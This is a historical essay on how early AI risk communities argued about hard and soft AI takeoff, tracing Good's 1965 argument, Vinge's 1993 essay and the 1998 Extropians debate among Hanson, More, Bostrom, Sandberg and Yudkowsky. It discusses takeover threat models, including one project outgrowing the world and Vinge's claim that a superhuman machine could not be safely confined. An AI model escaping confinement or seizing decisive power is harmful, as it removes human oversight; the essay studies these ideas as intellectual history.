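# How early AI risk communities came to favour particular AI takeoff scenarios

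## Takeoff scenarios, the people who discussed them and the records they left

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A hard, or fast, takeoff takes minutes to months, and people who describe one usually imagine it happening within a single project. A soft takeoff, which some writers call "slow" or "gradual", takes years or decades and happens across much of the economy. From the 1990s onwards, a fairly small group of futurists, programmers and academics argued about which to expect, first on email lists and later on blogs. A good part of today's AI safety field grew out of those conversations.

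It is unclear how far this small group agreed that a hard takeoff was likely. Some of its best-known members argued against the hard takeoff for years, and others thought it merely possible, though someone who reads the old messages now could easily conclude that the group as a whole expected one. Whatever agreement there was needs explaining, because nobody at the time had a machine anywhere near human level to study.

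### Four claims in one phrase

"Hard takeoff" bundles several claims. The editors of LessWrong, the community site that hosted much of the later argument, define it as an expansion over minutes, days or months, and in the next sentence call it fast, abrupt and local. They also tie it to the intelligence explosion, the idea that machines able to design better machines would start a runaway, which brings in a claim about the cause. That makes four:

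- Short duration: the whole passage takes months at most. The answer depends on where one stops the clock. LessWrong's editors stop it when the AI could control the fate of civilization, which may come well after it first outthinks everybody.
- Discontinuity: ability jumps well above what earlier trends would have predicted.
- Locality: one project outgrows the rest of the world by itself.
- Self-improvement as the cause: AI gets better quickly because AI is doing the designing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught theorist who became the best-known advocate of the hard takeoff, used the term "seed AI" for a program, possibly far below human level, whose job is to improve its own code.

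Speed, locality and discontinuity need not occur together. If economic growth kept speeding up everywhere, AI could go from human level to far beyond it within a year while a dozen laboratories stayed level with one another and every trend line stayed smooth. Or one laboratory could make a startling jump and then spend twenty years on the next step. In *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), the mathematician and science fiction novelist Vernor Vinge ranked as most likely a very hard takeoff through "fine-grained distribution", which would be fast but not very local.

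The speed of a takeoff is also a separate question from its cause. LessWrong's editors credit Yudkowsky with two reasons for expecting a hard takeoff over a soft one, neither of which requires the AI to redesign itself. An AI might find large unused resources available to it (an "overhang"), and small improvements seem to matter a great deal to general intelligence, since a small genetic difference separates humans from chimpanzees.

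The meanings of the terms also changed over time. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a definition under which a world economy that doubles in four years counts as "slow". Two people can therefore agree about how quickly events will unfold but label that speed differently, or use the same label for different speeds. A historian can therefore learn less than it seems from a message that only states a belief in "hard takeoff".

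### Good's argument of 1965

The claim about self-improvement has the clearest pedigree. Irving John Good, a British statistician, published the standard version, and most of the people in this history knew it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
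2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first three steps are hard to fault. The argument depends mainly on the fourth, which Good supports only with the word "unquestionably". "Better" could mean only slightly better, and each improvement could be harder to find than the last, so progress from one machine to the next could be slow or level off. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) opens with Good's paragraph and acknowledges that many people have questioned it.

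A second gap matters more for takeoff. Good's argument starts from a machine that already far surpasses everyone. If takeoff is the passage from human level to that point, it is over before step 1 begins, and the four steps concern only what happens afterwards. Good discusses the passage itself only in an aside. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good conceded that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but replied that if anyone could build one, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent. This guess about money suggests a narrow gap between human and superhuman ability, which a believer in fast takeoff would welcome, but Good doesn't derive the figure or say how long the passage would take.

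Good's argument does not specify how fast machines would improve. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but that is a forecast of the date. His closest remark about pace suggests, if anything, gradual improvement. He was responding to a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and wrote that such a machine could still "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

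As for locality, Good pictured a single machine because of its price. Simulating every neuron in a brain at ten dollars apiece would cost about a hundred billion dollars, and Good doubted that backers would put up more than about a hundred million pounds. Good did not suggest in the paper that the owners of the first machine would leave all rivals behind.

The idea predates 1965. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes Good describing the same "explosion" in 1959. It also quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected that thinking machines, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing's remark does concern time, but he gave no figure.

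### Vinge and the question of how long

Vinge (1993) added dates to the discussion in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and he based his forecast largely on that trend.

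Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would pull ahead of us in the same way, and since their progress would include making even more intelligent minds, each round would take less time than the last. Vinge concluded that the change would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and would perhaps surprise even the researchers who set it off.

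Vinge then asks what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after that, a phrase that later readers remembered, and answers that we will be in the "Post-Human era". Strictly, the phrase only specifies a time at which to consider the world, and Vinge offers only the rise of humankind as a guide to what one would see. But it does imply that the transition would be complete within weeks, and readers could reasonably take it as an estimate of duration. Vinge gives no calculation that favours weeks over years.

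Another passage helps explain why a timescale of weeks seemed natural. To argue that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine, Vinge imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of outside time. But Vinge called speed alone "weak superhumanity" and suggested that a thousand years of sped-up dog thoughts might never add up to a human insight. A fast mind also gains much less from its speed if it has to wait for experiments or new chips, and how much less became one of the main points in dispute.

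The essay is less definite on the other two claims than its reputation suggests. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier road than pure AI, and that the internet was progressing fastest and might reach superhuman intelligence first, so the essay does not centre on a single laboratory. Vinge also described how a runaway could fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Engineers would then be unable to automate the design work that further progress required, and hardware performance would level off.

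This essay does not contain the contrast between hard and soft takeoff, though people often trace it there. Vinge was using both terms by 1998 and explained them in notes written in 2003 for a reprint. In these notes, which accompany the essay in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, a hard takeoff takes "just a few hundred hours" (two or three weeks), as in Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", and a soft takeoff takes decades, perhaps more than a century. Neither term covers takeoffs lasting between a month and ten years, the range where much later opinion settled. Two years after writing the notes, Vinge gave shorter times for both. Vinge (2005), *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, put a hard takeoff at perhaps under 100 hours, with no obvious precursors, and a soft one at "years".

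The same talk shows that "favouring" a takeoff can mean either hoping for it or thinking it likely. Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, because people could plan for it and experiment along the way, and found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one. Yet one of the slides grants the hard takeoff "plausibility -- even likelihood". An older community wiki entry, LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, lists Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as people who think a soft takeoff preferable, and records wide agreement that a hard one is something to avoid. These are views about which takeoff would be better. To learn whether the same people agreed about what would happen, one has to read what they wrote to each other.

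### The four venues

The people who discussed takeoff scenarios wrote first on the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. The Extropy Institute, a group of technological optimists, ran it for discussion of life extension, nanotechnology, space, free markets and AI. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) names notable members including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the programmers Hal Finney and Wei Dai, and Yudkowsky. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the list at its height as very intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". He also reported a complaint that members discussed too little of what to do now, and announced a new list for people who wanted to act.

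The SL4 mailing list followed, with its first email on 6 February 2000. The name stands for Shock Level Four, from Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a future technology is. According to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by a member of both lists, the thinking was that most people cannot reason coherently about technology several levels beyond what they already know, so those who can should have a place of their own. The Singularity Institute, the organisation around Yudkowsky's work that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in July of that year. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, because it preferred advanced topics to repeated discussion of the basics. Its contributors had, more or less by definition, already accepted that superhuman AI was worth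 taking seriously.

Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. It covered human error in general and drew a wider set of writers. An early snapshot lists 21 contributors, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Bostrom, Finney, Hanson and Yudkowsky had been Extropians, while others, such as the philosopher Michael Huemer and the economist Justin Wolfers, came from ordinary academic careers. Hanson and Yudkowsky held their long debate on takeoff on the blog in November and December 2008.

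LessWrong opened in February 2009, seeded with Yudkowsky's posts from Overcoming Bias. Readers could register, comment and vote. The votes are a new kind of evidence because they left a visible count of readers' approval. They also gave the community a new way to put pressure on its members.

### What the records leave out

These records are unusually rich evidence of who believed what. The builder of the interactive Extropians archive counts about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The messages are dated, and their authors usually quoted what they were answering, so a reader can compare what someone wrote in 1998 with what they wrote ten years later without relying on anybody's memory.

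But the record includes only subscribers who posted. It omits anyone who found the case for a hard takeoff silly and left without posting, and anyone who found it obviously right and had nothing to add. Much of the discussion also happened elsewhere. SL4 held its first live chat in February 2002, and the memoirist remembers the list dying down after a couple of years while its members spent their time on IRC, a live chat system, which helped bring the community together.

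The public record of the Extropians' list also lacks its first five years or so, including 1993, when Vinge's essay came out. The Extropians' first reactions to the essay are therefore mostly lost, and some of them had been discussing these ideas for half a decade by the time the record begins. Muehlhauser understood that they had agreed to keep everything before 1998 private. Wei Dai then noticed that the files Muehlhauser had collected went back to 1996, and Muehlhauser supposed he had got the year wrong. A second gap, of about a year and a half in the early 2000s, separates the old list from its successor.

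Participants have preserved the records that survive. The original host of the Extropians files told search engines to ignore them, so for years the posts could not be found through Google, until Wei Dai put up a mirror in 2012. There is no sign that anyone has tampered with the copies. More caution is warranted with the histories. Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute when he compiled his timeline, and MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded, published the book of his debate with Hanson. One stated purpose of Muehlhauser's timeline, however, was to reduce "unwarranted hero worship", and it traces most of the ideas to people outside the community. Still, people who lost interest in 2001 had little reason to write a history.

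### Three kinds of explanation

The members of such a group may mostly agree because of who joins, stays, leaves or gets thrown out, without anyone changing their mind. If this sorting explains the agreement, individuals' views should hold steady from year to year while the membership turns over, newcomers should already hold the shared view when they arrive, and a breakaway list such as SL4 should have more uniform views than its parent list from the first month.

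Influence means that members change their views because of what other members believe. Signs of it would include people moving towards a respected figure's view without citing a new reason, appeals to what the smart people on the list think, and opinions that vary more when people give them separately than in front of each other.

The third explanation is that the arguments and evidence persuaded people on their merits. If so, people should be able to name the argument that changed their minds, and they should return to their earlier view if that argument fails. Outsiders who encountered the same argument without the community's social influence should also have changed their minds.

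One memoirist joined the Extropians list in the late 1990s, probably because of nanobots or cryonics, and then the smaller list that Yudkowsky had set up for people who could handle the most shocking ideas. There Yudkowsky made "lots of arguments" that AI would be dangerous by default. The memoirist was "eventually convinced", but remembers feeling too stupid to help with the work.

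## The 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity on the Extropians list

In August 1998 Robin Hanson tried to start a discussion focused enough to test the idea of the singularity, Vinge's name for the change that superhuman intelligence would bring. In his experience, conversations about the singularity covered many topics and settled none of them, so he asked everyone to discuss only Vinge's views, and Vinge would then reply. The exchange left a fairly clear record of what some active members of the community thought about takeoff, ten years before Hanson's better-known debate with Yudkowsky.

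*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people Hanson invited to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. Hanson (1998) told the Extropians list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that he had asked for comments of up to 1,500 words, and that anyone could join the open discussion, which ran for two weeks from 6 September. He had also invited Good, Minsky, Drexler, Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economists Hal Varian and Brad DeLong, but none of these seven sent a comment.

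The thirteen were the science fiction authors Gregory Benford and David Brin; Damien Broderick, an Australian writer with a recent book on the singularity; Bostrom; Alexander Chislenko, who was designing an economy of software agents; Hanson; Peter McCluskey; Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of the Extropy Institute; the physicist Michael Nielsen; Mitchell Porter; Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist; Damien Sullivan; and Yudkowsky, then 18. Hanson chose the invitees, edited the discussion and was one of its sceptics, so the split among thirteen volunteers is weak evidence of the balance of opinion on the list. The discussion is much better evidence of the reasons people had for their views.

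### How the comments divide

Three questions matter for takeoff: whether superintelligence would follow quickly from human-level AI, whether it would change the world in weeks or over years, and whether one group could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson did not ask anyone these questions, so the answers in the table below are interpretations of short essays that are often mainly about something else.

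| Commenter | Superintelligence soon after human-level AI? | World changes in weeks or over years? | One group far ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benford | Not addressed | Friction slows it; no timescale | A few might be, but they would still depend on the rest |
| Brin | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Broderick | Not addressed | Steep eventually; thinks nobody knows the slope | Not addressed |
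| Bostrom | Not addressed directly | Possibly a very short time | Suspects so |
| Chislenko | Doubtful | Gradually, with faster periods | Not addressed |
| Hanson | No | Gradually, with spurts | Not addressed |
| McCluskey | Not addressed | An S-curve, not a sudden step; no timescale | Not addressed |
| More | No; perhaps years, decades or centuries | Over years or longer | No |
| Nielsen | Not addressed | Not addressed | Doubts that AIs would dominate people; nothing on rival groups |
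| Porter | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Sandberg | Not addressed | Not addressed | Unlikely |
| Sullivan | Not addressed | Fast minds might swamp everyone, but he doubts it | Not addressed |
| Yudkowsky | Yes, perhaps in a fraction of a second | Almost at once, after a slower build-up | Implied, since one seed AI is enough |

On the first question, only Yudkowsky clearly answered yes. Three people argued no or doubted it, and nine did not address it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought the world could change very quickly once superintelligence existed. Five people leaned towards gradual change, or at least towards some friction. Sullivan thought a sudden swamping was possible but not "entirely likely", and five took no position. On locality, two people were for, two were against, Benford was somewhere in between, and eight took no position.

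These comments show no consensus for or against a hard takeoff, because so many of the writers were discussing another of Vinge's claims, that humans could understand a superhuman world no better than goldfish understand ours. Vinge noted in his replies that the discussants criticised this claim most often. He added that people in earlier conversations had mostly objected to the idea that anyone could build a human-equivalent mind at all.

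Bostrom's comment goes some way to explaining the silence about speed. He pointed out that writers used "the singularity" for at least three different things:

- Verticality: technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: somebody creates superhuman AI.
- Unpredictability: beyond some date nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but a person could accept superintelligence, reject the other two, and still sound like a believer in the singularity. Brin, for instance, did not endorse any particular takeoff when he wrote that he believed in "the high likelihood of a coming singularity". He believed in it largely because the alternatives he could see were self-destruction and a retreat into traditional society.

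Bostrom agreed with much of what Vinge had written but doubted that the singularity would be unpredictable. He thought the speed of change would depend on nanotechnology, by which he meant machines able to build almost anything molecule by molecule, and he expected a superintelligence to develop it quickly. If both existed, turning the Earth into a giant computer within days was among the "most radical possibilities". Without nanotechnology that would presumably not happen, though important features of the world might still change in a very short time. He thought nanotechnology alone would not be enough for a singularity, because people would still have to design all the complicated machines, and it would presumably take several years before most things were made with nanotechnology.

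### More's "Surge, not a Singularity"

Max More gave the fullest case against a fast takeoff. He had no doubt that someone would eventually build human-level AI, but he questioned the jump from there to superintelligence. He noticed that this was an odd position, since most people who heard Vinge's idea doubted human-level AI but didn't question the jump.

He granted that a human-level AI could speed up by running on faster hardware. But he thought a very fast mind would still have to wait for its experiments and work with slower people, and would be no more imaginative than before. A few such minds would make little difference to the world, while millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" without a break in the trend. He also questioned why a human-level AI would be able to make smarter minds when cognitive scientists, who have the same level of intelligence,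 had not managed to raise human intelligence. More thought that a community of researchers could match the speed of a single fast AI by dividing up the work.

That last point has two weaknesses. Research involves long chains of steps that each depend on the one before, and faster thinking speeds up such work in a way that adding people does not. Human scientists also cannot edit their own brains. More could answer both objections by saying that speed and access to one's own brain are of little use without a theory of intelligence. He wrote that faster thinking would not matter much "without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence".

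The second half of More's argument was that even a superintelligence that arrived overnight would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change the world outside the laboratory, and would mostly have to work at their pace. As evidence, he noted that businesses had used computers for decades, but apparent productivity gains had begun to show only in the few years before he wrote, as companies reorganised their work around the machines. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from people and machines growing together, in which case it might spread quickly and speed up the whole economy, a result he called "a Surge, not a Singularity".

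More thought physical changes would take time "unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appear before the superintelligence". Bostrom thought the order hardly mattered, since a superintelligence would soon develop nanotechnology itself. Much of their disagreement is about whether a superintelligence would need the existing economy to build its tools. More's example of office computers is a good guide to how slowly change would come if it did, but not if it could build them with a small laboratory and some clever chemistry. Neither estimated how long the laboratory work would take.

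### Easy gains, giraffes and mobile phones

Hanson challenged the argument for an intelligence explosion. He summarised Vinge's claim as "smarter entities reproduce even smarter entities faster", and described how some people pictured it. An engineer redesigns itself to be 1 percent smarter, which makes it work faster, so each further 1 percent takes less time than the last. With these assumptions, intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. Hanson pointed out that this result depends on the task "make myself 1 percent smarter" staying equally hard.

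He thought further improvement was more likely to get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and each further year of schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady rate. His best example was the computer industry. For decades engineers had used better and better computers to design the next generation of chips, which in effect made the engineers much smarter, but Moore's law (the regular doubling in what chips could do) had not sped up. He explained, "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

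Hanson then argued that if faster or smarter minds cut the cost of some kinds of work, world output would jump once but would not necessarily grow faster afterwards. There were reasons to think that growth speeds up as the world economy gets larger, but this had been happening for millennia and implied only that the historical acceleration would continue. Even so, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published that June, Hanson (1998) argued that historical trends could carry the world into a much faster mode of growth in roughly another century and a half. A new technology might bring that forward, but only if it greatly raised the return on investment.

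By 1998 Chislenko no longer expected a single turning point, one of the few changes of mind these comments record. In the early 1970s his father, a theoretical biologist, had drawn him a graph of the evolution of complex systems, from galaxies to the recent technological revolution. On a logarithmic scale the doubling periods fell on a straight line that reached the axis at 2030, and seeing this was one of the most exciting moments of his studies. Over the next 25 years he changed his mind several times about which factors to watch, and saw everyone else do the same. People had projected population growth until it slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and now they were projecting computer memory and speed. As an example of a trend that could not continue, he described working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.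 He suspected that people always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak.

Chislenko also doubted that hardware would be enough. If programmers could model a small insect now, a million times more memory and speed would give them "a lot of very fast insects". To get further, they would need better design methods, which would have to come from slow humans or slow evolutionary programs. Vinge replied that he agreed about the fashion for whatever is hottest, but thought computing deserved its special place because of its plausible connection with superhuman intelligence. This is a fair answer to Chislenko's giraffe argument but not to his insect argument, which questioned whether computing had that connection.

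Sandberg took up locality, asking whether new technology spreads faster than it accumulates. If it accumulates faster, the leaders use each advance to reach the next one sooner, and exponential growth turns a small lead into an enormous one. He weighed this against the forces that spread knowledge, such as trade, published research and the spread of consumer goods. In 1980s Sweden, almost nobody but the rich owned a mobile phone, but by 1998 a sizeable share of Swedes had one. For the technologies he looked at, the spread was getting faster over time.

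Sandberg's other argument was that people specialise as knowledge grows, so a project would need specialists in every field to lead in all of them. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely lay somewhere between "the entire world economy and the population of a small nation". He also listed the conditions under which a technology would give its first owner power over everybody else. Rival technologies would have to be unable to stop it, even through hiding or infiltration. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a competitor, able to detect attempts, and willing to use its power despite desperate counterattacks. Nuclear weapons had not met these conditions, and he expected that AI and nanotechnology would not either, because there would already be plenty of prior research and rival groups when the first project succeeded.

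The argument about specialists depends on the specialists being people, who take decades to train. If an AI could learn many specialities and then copy itself, the minimum group might shrink to one machine and its owner. Sandberg conceded that he had made few assumptions about ways of amplifying intelligence, and that such methods might increase both growth and diffusion. He argued that many groups would go through a takeoff more or less together, but he did not estimate how long it would take, and nothing he wrote rules out a fast one.

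### Yudkowsky's case for a very fast takeoff

Yudkowsky's comment differs in tone from all of these. He presented a numbered series of "facts" about the singularity, noting that English lacks a word for "informed guess". He divided the process into two stages. In the slower one, which can last a generation, the first beings smarter than humans complicate history, wealth grows and society breaks down. Near the end of this stage, someone spends perhaps less than a year writing a seed AI, which starts out far less able than a human. In the faster stage, the AI improves its own code, the improved version is better at improving code, and the process "can take a fraction of a second". His T-shirts said "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target and not a prediction.

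Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and inevitable. Vinge admitted in reply that he felt "great emotional resonance" with this view, and gave that as a reason to be careful. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies had paired those two claims, whether or not the claims were true, though he added that sometimes they are.

A comment of 1,500 words left no room for the mechanism, so Yudkowsky wrote a longer answer to More. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, describes a seed AI by three quantities. Power is the computing hardware it has. Efficiency is how much intelligence it gets out of that hardware. Intelligence in turn determines how well it can rewrite its code, and so its efficiency. The loop runs as follows:

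1. The AI gains some intelligence.
2. It uses this to make its code more efficient.
3. On the same hardware, more efficient code yields a further gain in intelligence.
4. If that gain is at least as large as the one before, or large enough to sustain the reaction, the process continues. If the gains keep shrinking, it stalls.

If each gain permits another half as large, an initial gain of 10 points leads to 5, then 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20. If each gain permits another of equal size, the total keeps growing until the hardware runs out. The outcome therefore depends on the ratio between successive gains, which nobody had measured, and no such machine had been built. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would stall somewhere below human level, because it could tune its existing parts but did not understand its own architecture well enough to design new ones. Once past that point, he expected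 it to shoot up through the human range without stopping. He thought that a program with human abilities would already be well beyond human level, since it could combine conscious thought with a computer's speed at routine calculation, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could examine a million moves in a blink.

More's objection troubled him, and he wrote more than once that it could be right. Nearly all humans have about the same level of intelligence, which may be a coincidence but might also reflect a barrier that would stop any mind, including an AI. He answered that humans do not design their own brains. Genes and a fairly simple wiring process do, so if a barrier exists, it limits that process and need not limit a programmer with human abilities. He even allowed that, with an unlucky combination of hardware and efficiency, an AI might stay at human level for years before surpassing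 it, with ten years as the upper limit. This is far longer than a fraction of a second, and someone who had read only his comment would not have known that he allowed for it.

Yudkowsky and Hanson were soon arguing on the list about whether progress in AI comes from a few large insights or many small ones. Hanson reasoned that if it came from half a dozen large ones, they would fit on a page, and anyone who had read and understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that the central idea of general relativity fits in two sentences and takes years to understand. He also stated the main insights of five AI approaches in about a sentence each. The relativity example seems to support Hanson at least as much, because if two sentences take years to understand, most of what a physicist knows is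 not contained in them.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to learn from Douglas Lenat's work. Lenat had written EURISKO, a program that could use its rules of thumb to improve those same rules, which was about as close to a seed AI as anyone had come. He concluded that researchers had already found most of the big improvements, and turned to entering everyday facts into a computer by hand, in a project called CYC. Hanson trusted Lenat's conclusion because he saw him as the person best placed to know. Yudkowsky wrote "Lenat's wrong", and pointed out that CYC had failed in its major goals.

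Hanson's strongest point in this exchange was that where history shows sharp breaks, they are in the rate of growth and not in the level. The Cro-Magnons, the first modern humans in Europe, did not multiply a hundredfold within a few years of arriving. Yudkowsky answered that no earlier case was comparable, because evolution had improved human intelligence and intelligence had improved culture, but intelligence had never improved itself. In his notation, past progress followed y′ = P(evolution) or y′ = P(technology), where something outside the mind sets the pace, while a seed AI would follow y′ = P(y), where the pace depends on the mind's own ability, y. If he was right, historical growth rates are poor evidence of how fast a seed AI would improve. But y′ = P(y) doesn't determine that speed either. Growth is linear if P(y) is constant, exponential if P(y) rises in proportion to y, and slows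 if P(y) falls as y rises.

Yudkowsky offered to bet "all my worldly possessions" that a real AI would not follow his equation. He used it only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies, and based his actual forecast on imagining the AI's design in detail. He ended with "so here I stop", having concluded that everyone else's projections rested on flawed assumptions and that, by the principle of mediocrity, his own probably did too.

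### The doubling example

The simplest of Yudkowsky's examples concerned computer speed. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AIs running on those computers then take over the engineering. The AIs still need two years of thinking for each doubling, but after every doubling they think twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on:

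2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the machines are about a thousand times faster and just under four years have passed. The next ten doublings take about a day and a half. Taken literally, this pattern implies infinite speed at the end of year four.

Hanson objected, and Yudkowsky replied that the example was only an illustration, much as he had done with his equation. But Hanson's point about easy gains applies directly to the example. If each doubling takes *d* times as much thought as the one before, it lasts *d*/2 times as long, and all the doublings together take 4/(2 − *d*) years, provided *d* is less than 2. If the work never gets harder (*d* = 1), the total is four years. If each doubling takes 50% more thought than the last (*d* = 1.5), the total is eight years. If each takes twice as much (*d* = 2), every doubling takes two years, as in ordinary Moore's law, and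 there is no runaway. Hanson's observation that better tools had not accelerated Moore's law suggests that the work had been getting harder about as fast as engineers were getting better at it.

More's point about waiting for experiments also applies here. If each doubling required one month in a factory that did not speed up, ten doublings would take at least ten months, a hundred would take more than eight years, and the total time would grow without limit. The example also lasts four years, half of it spent on the first doubling, and ends with machines that are only faster. It is weak support for a takeoff in a fraction of a second, and Yudkowsky did not rely on it for that.

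By then Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what would count as an argument. Yudkowsky thought a debate about takeoff had to concern how a specific AI design would behave, since otherwise people were just "battling analogies", which nobody could resolve. Hanson found the design opaque and its assumptions unusual, and complained about spending more time trying to understand Yudkowsky's concept of the singularity than Vinge's. On 17 September he asked Yudkowsky which analogies he would accept, and offered a list that ran from the growth of cities to the domestication of animals. If Yudkowsky accepted none, Hanson wanted him to state his theory concisely and say whether anyone else used it and what evidence could support it. Hanson's questions were reasonable, but Yudkowsky also had a point, since a list of past cases would not include a process that had never happened before.

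### Vinge's ranking and the end of the discussion

Hanson began that message of 17 September by observing that Yudkowsky "seems to be the only person here willing to defend" explosive growth, meaning a sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy. It is tempting to read this as a head count, with one believer on a list of sceptics. Yet only the day before, Hanson had forwarded a message to the list in which Vinge ranked the possible outcomes from most to least probable, as of the morning of 15 September:

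1. A very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution, meaning that the intelligence arises across a great many small connected machines.
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.
3. Two outcomes tied: the amplification of human intelligence, which might be slow to develop and then explosive, and "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually merge into a single organism, probably with a very gentle takeoff.

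Vinge, whose concept the list was discussing, ranked a very hard takeoff first. He called it "really foolish" to bet and gave no probabilities, so he may have thought even his first choice was well under 50% likely. He also took his second choice seriously. In his replies to the comments, he had described it as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which held that the most software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Hardware a thousand times better would then bring only ten times the improvement that a single doubling brings. He would take continued failures of large software projects as a sign that the world was heading that way, and a shift by programmers to less predictable, more biological methods as a sign that the singularity was coming.

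Hanson's remark was about people who would defend the claim, a smaller group than those who believed it. Even so, it was slightly too strong. Six days earlier, Hanson had replied to another member, John Clark, who argued that an AI would change very fast because it could pass on whatever it learned directly, without waiting for genes. Hanson said this suggested faster change, all else being equal, but that "how fast" was exactly what was at issue.

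Vinge only briefly defended his view that the transition would be fast. Replying to More, he wrote that he expected it to be "superfast" but hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer". He thought a hard takeoff during an arms race was one of the few really deadly developments. He imagined two states taking larger and larger risks in the final hours, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good.

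Vinge explained his reasons by referring More to his answer to Bostrom, which repeated the analogy with evolution from his 1993 essay, in which minds that run simulations faster also progress faster. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with processor speed, and raised two difficulties. Over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, progress had sped up enormously while the processors, human brains, ran no faster. Over the last century, progress had not sped up much even though computers had become enormously faster. The first difficulty shows that something other than processor speed can matter a great deal. The second is less damaging, because humans still set the pace when a computer does only part of a job, and Vinge was writing about machines that would do all of it. But the analogy still gave no reason to expect weeks rather than decades.

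Hanson wanted Vinge to supply that step. He had opened the exchange with *Singularity discussion has begun* (Hanson 1998), which asked everyone to offer evidence and analysis "rather than just declaring our beliefs". Within a few days he was ready to settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. He seems to have lost patience after the message with the ranking, in which Vinge reduced his concept to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the resulting progress would be harder to understand than past progress. Neither claim was about speed. Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle" and said he had been wrong to think that Vinge had a specific enough analysis to hold a discussion together. He wrote that Vinge had "dramatic opinions" about how soon superhumans would come and how fast things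 would change afterwards, but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". Hanson saw the same pattern in Drexler, who had written a great deal about nanotechnology but, to Hanson's knowledge, had never publicly defended his private opinions about how fast it would change the world.

Vinge's university teaching may explain some of this. Before the discussion began, Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, passed on Vinge's warning that he might be "slow and/or brief" because of school. But Vinge had also had five years since the essay to work out why the change should take weeks, and he had by then answered thirteen commenters, two of whom asked him directly about timing.

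On 21 September Hanson thanked everybody for taking part and hoped that the discussion had "helped somewhat to clarify the state of the debate". Vinge and some others had already stopped participating. Hanson reported no agreement, and none of the main disputants announced a change of mind. Fifteen years later, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the thirteen comments. It left out Yudkowsky's, so the group in the book was more sceptical than the one Hanson had assembled.

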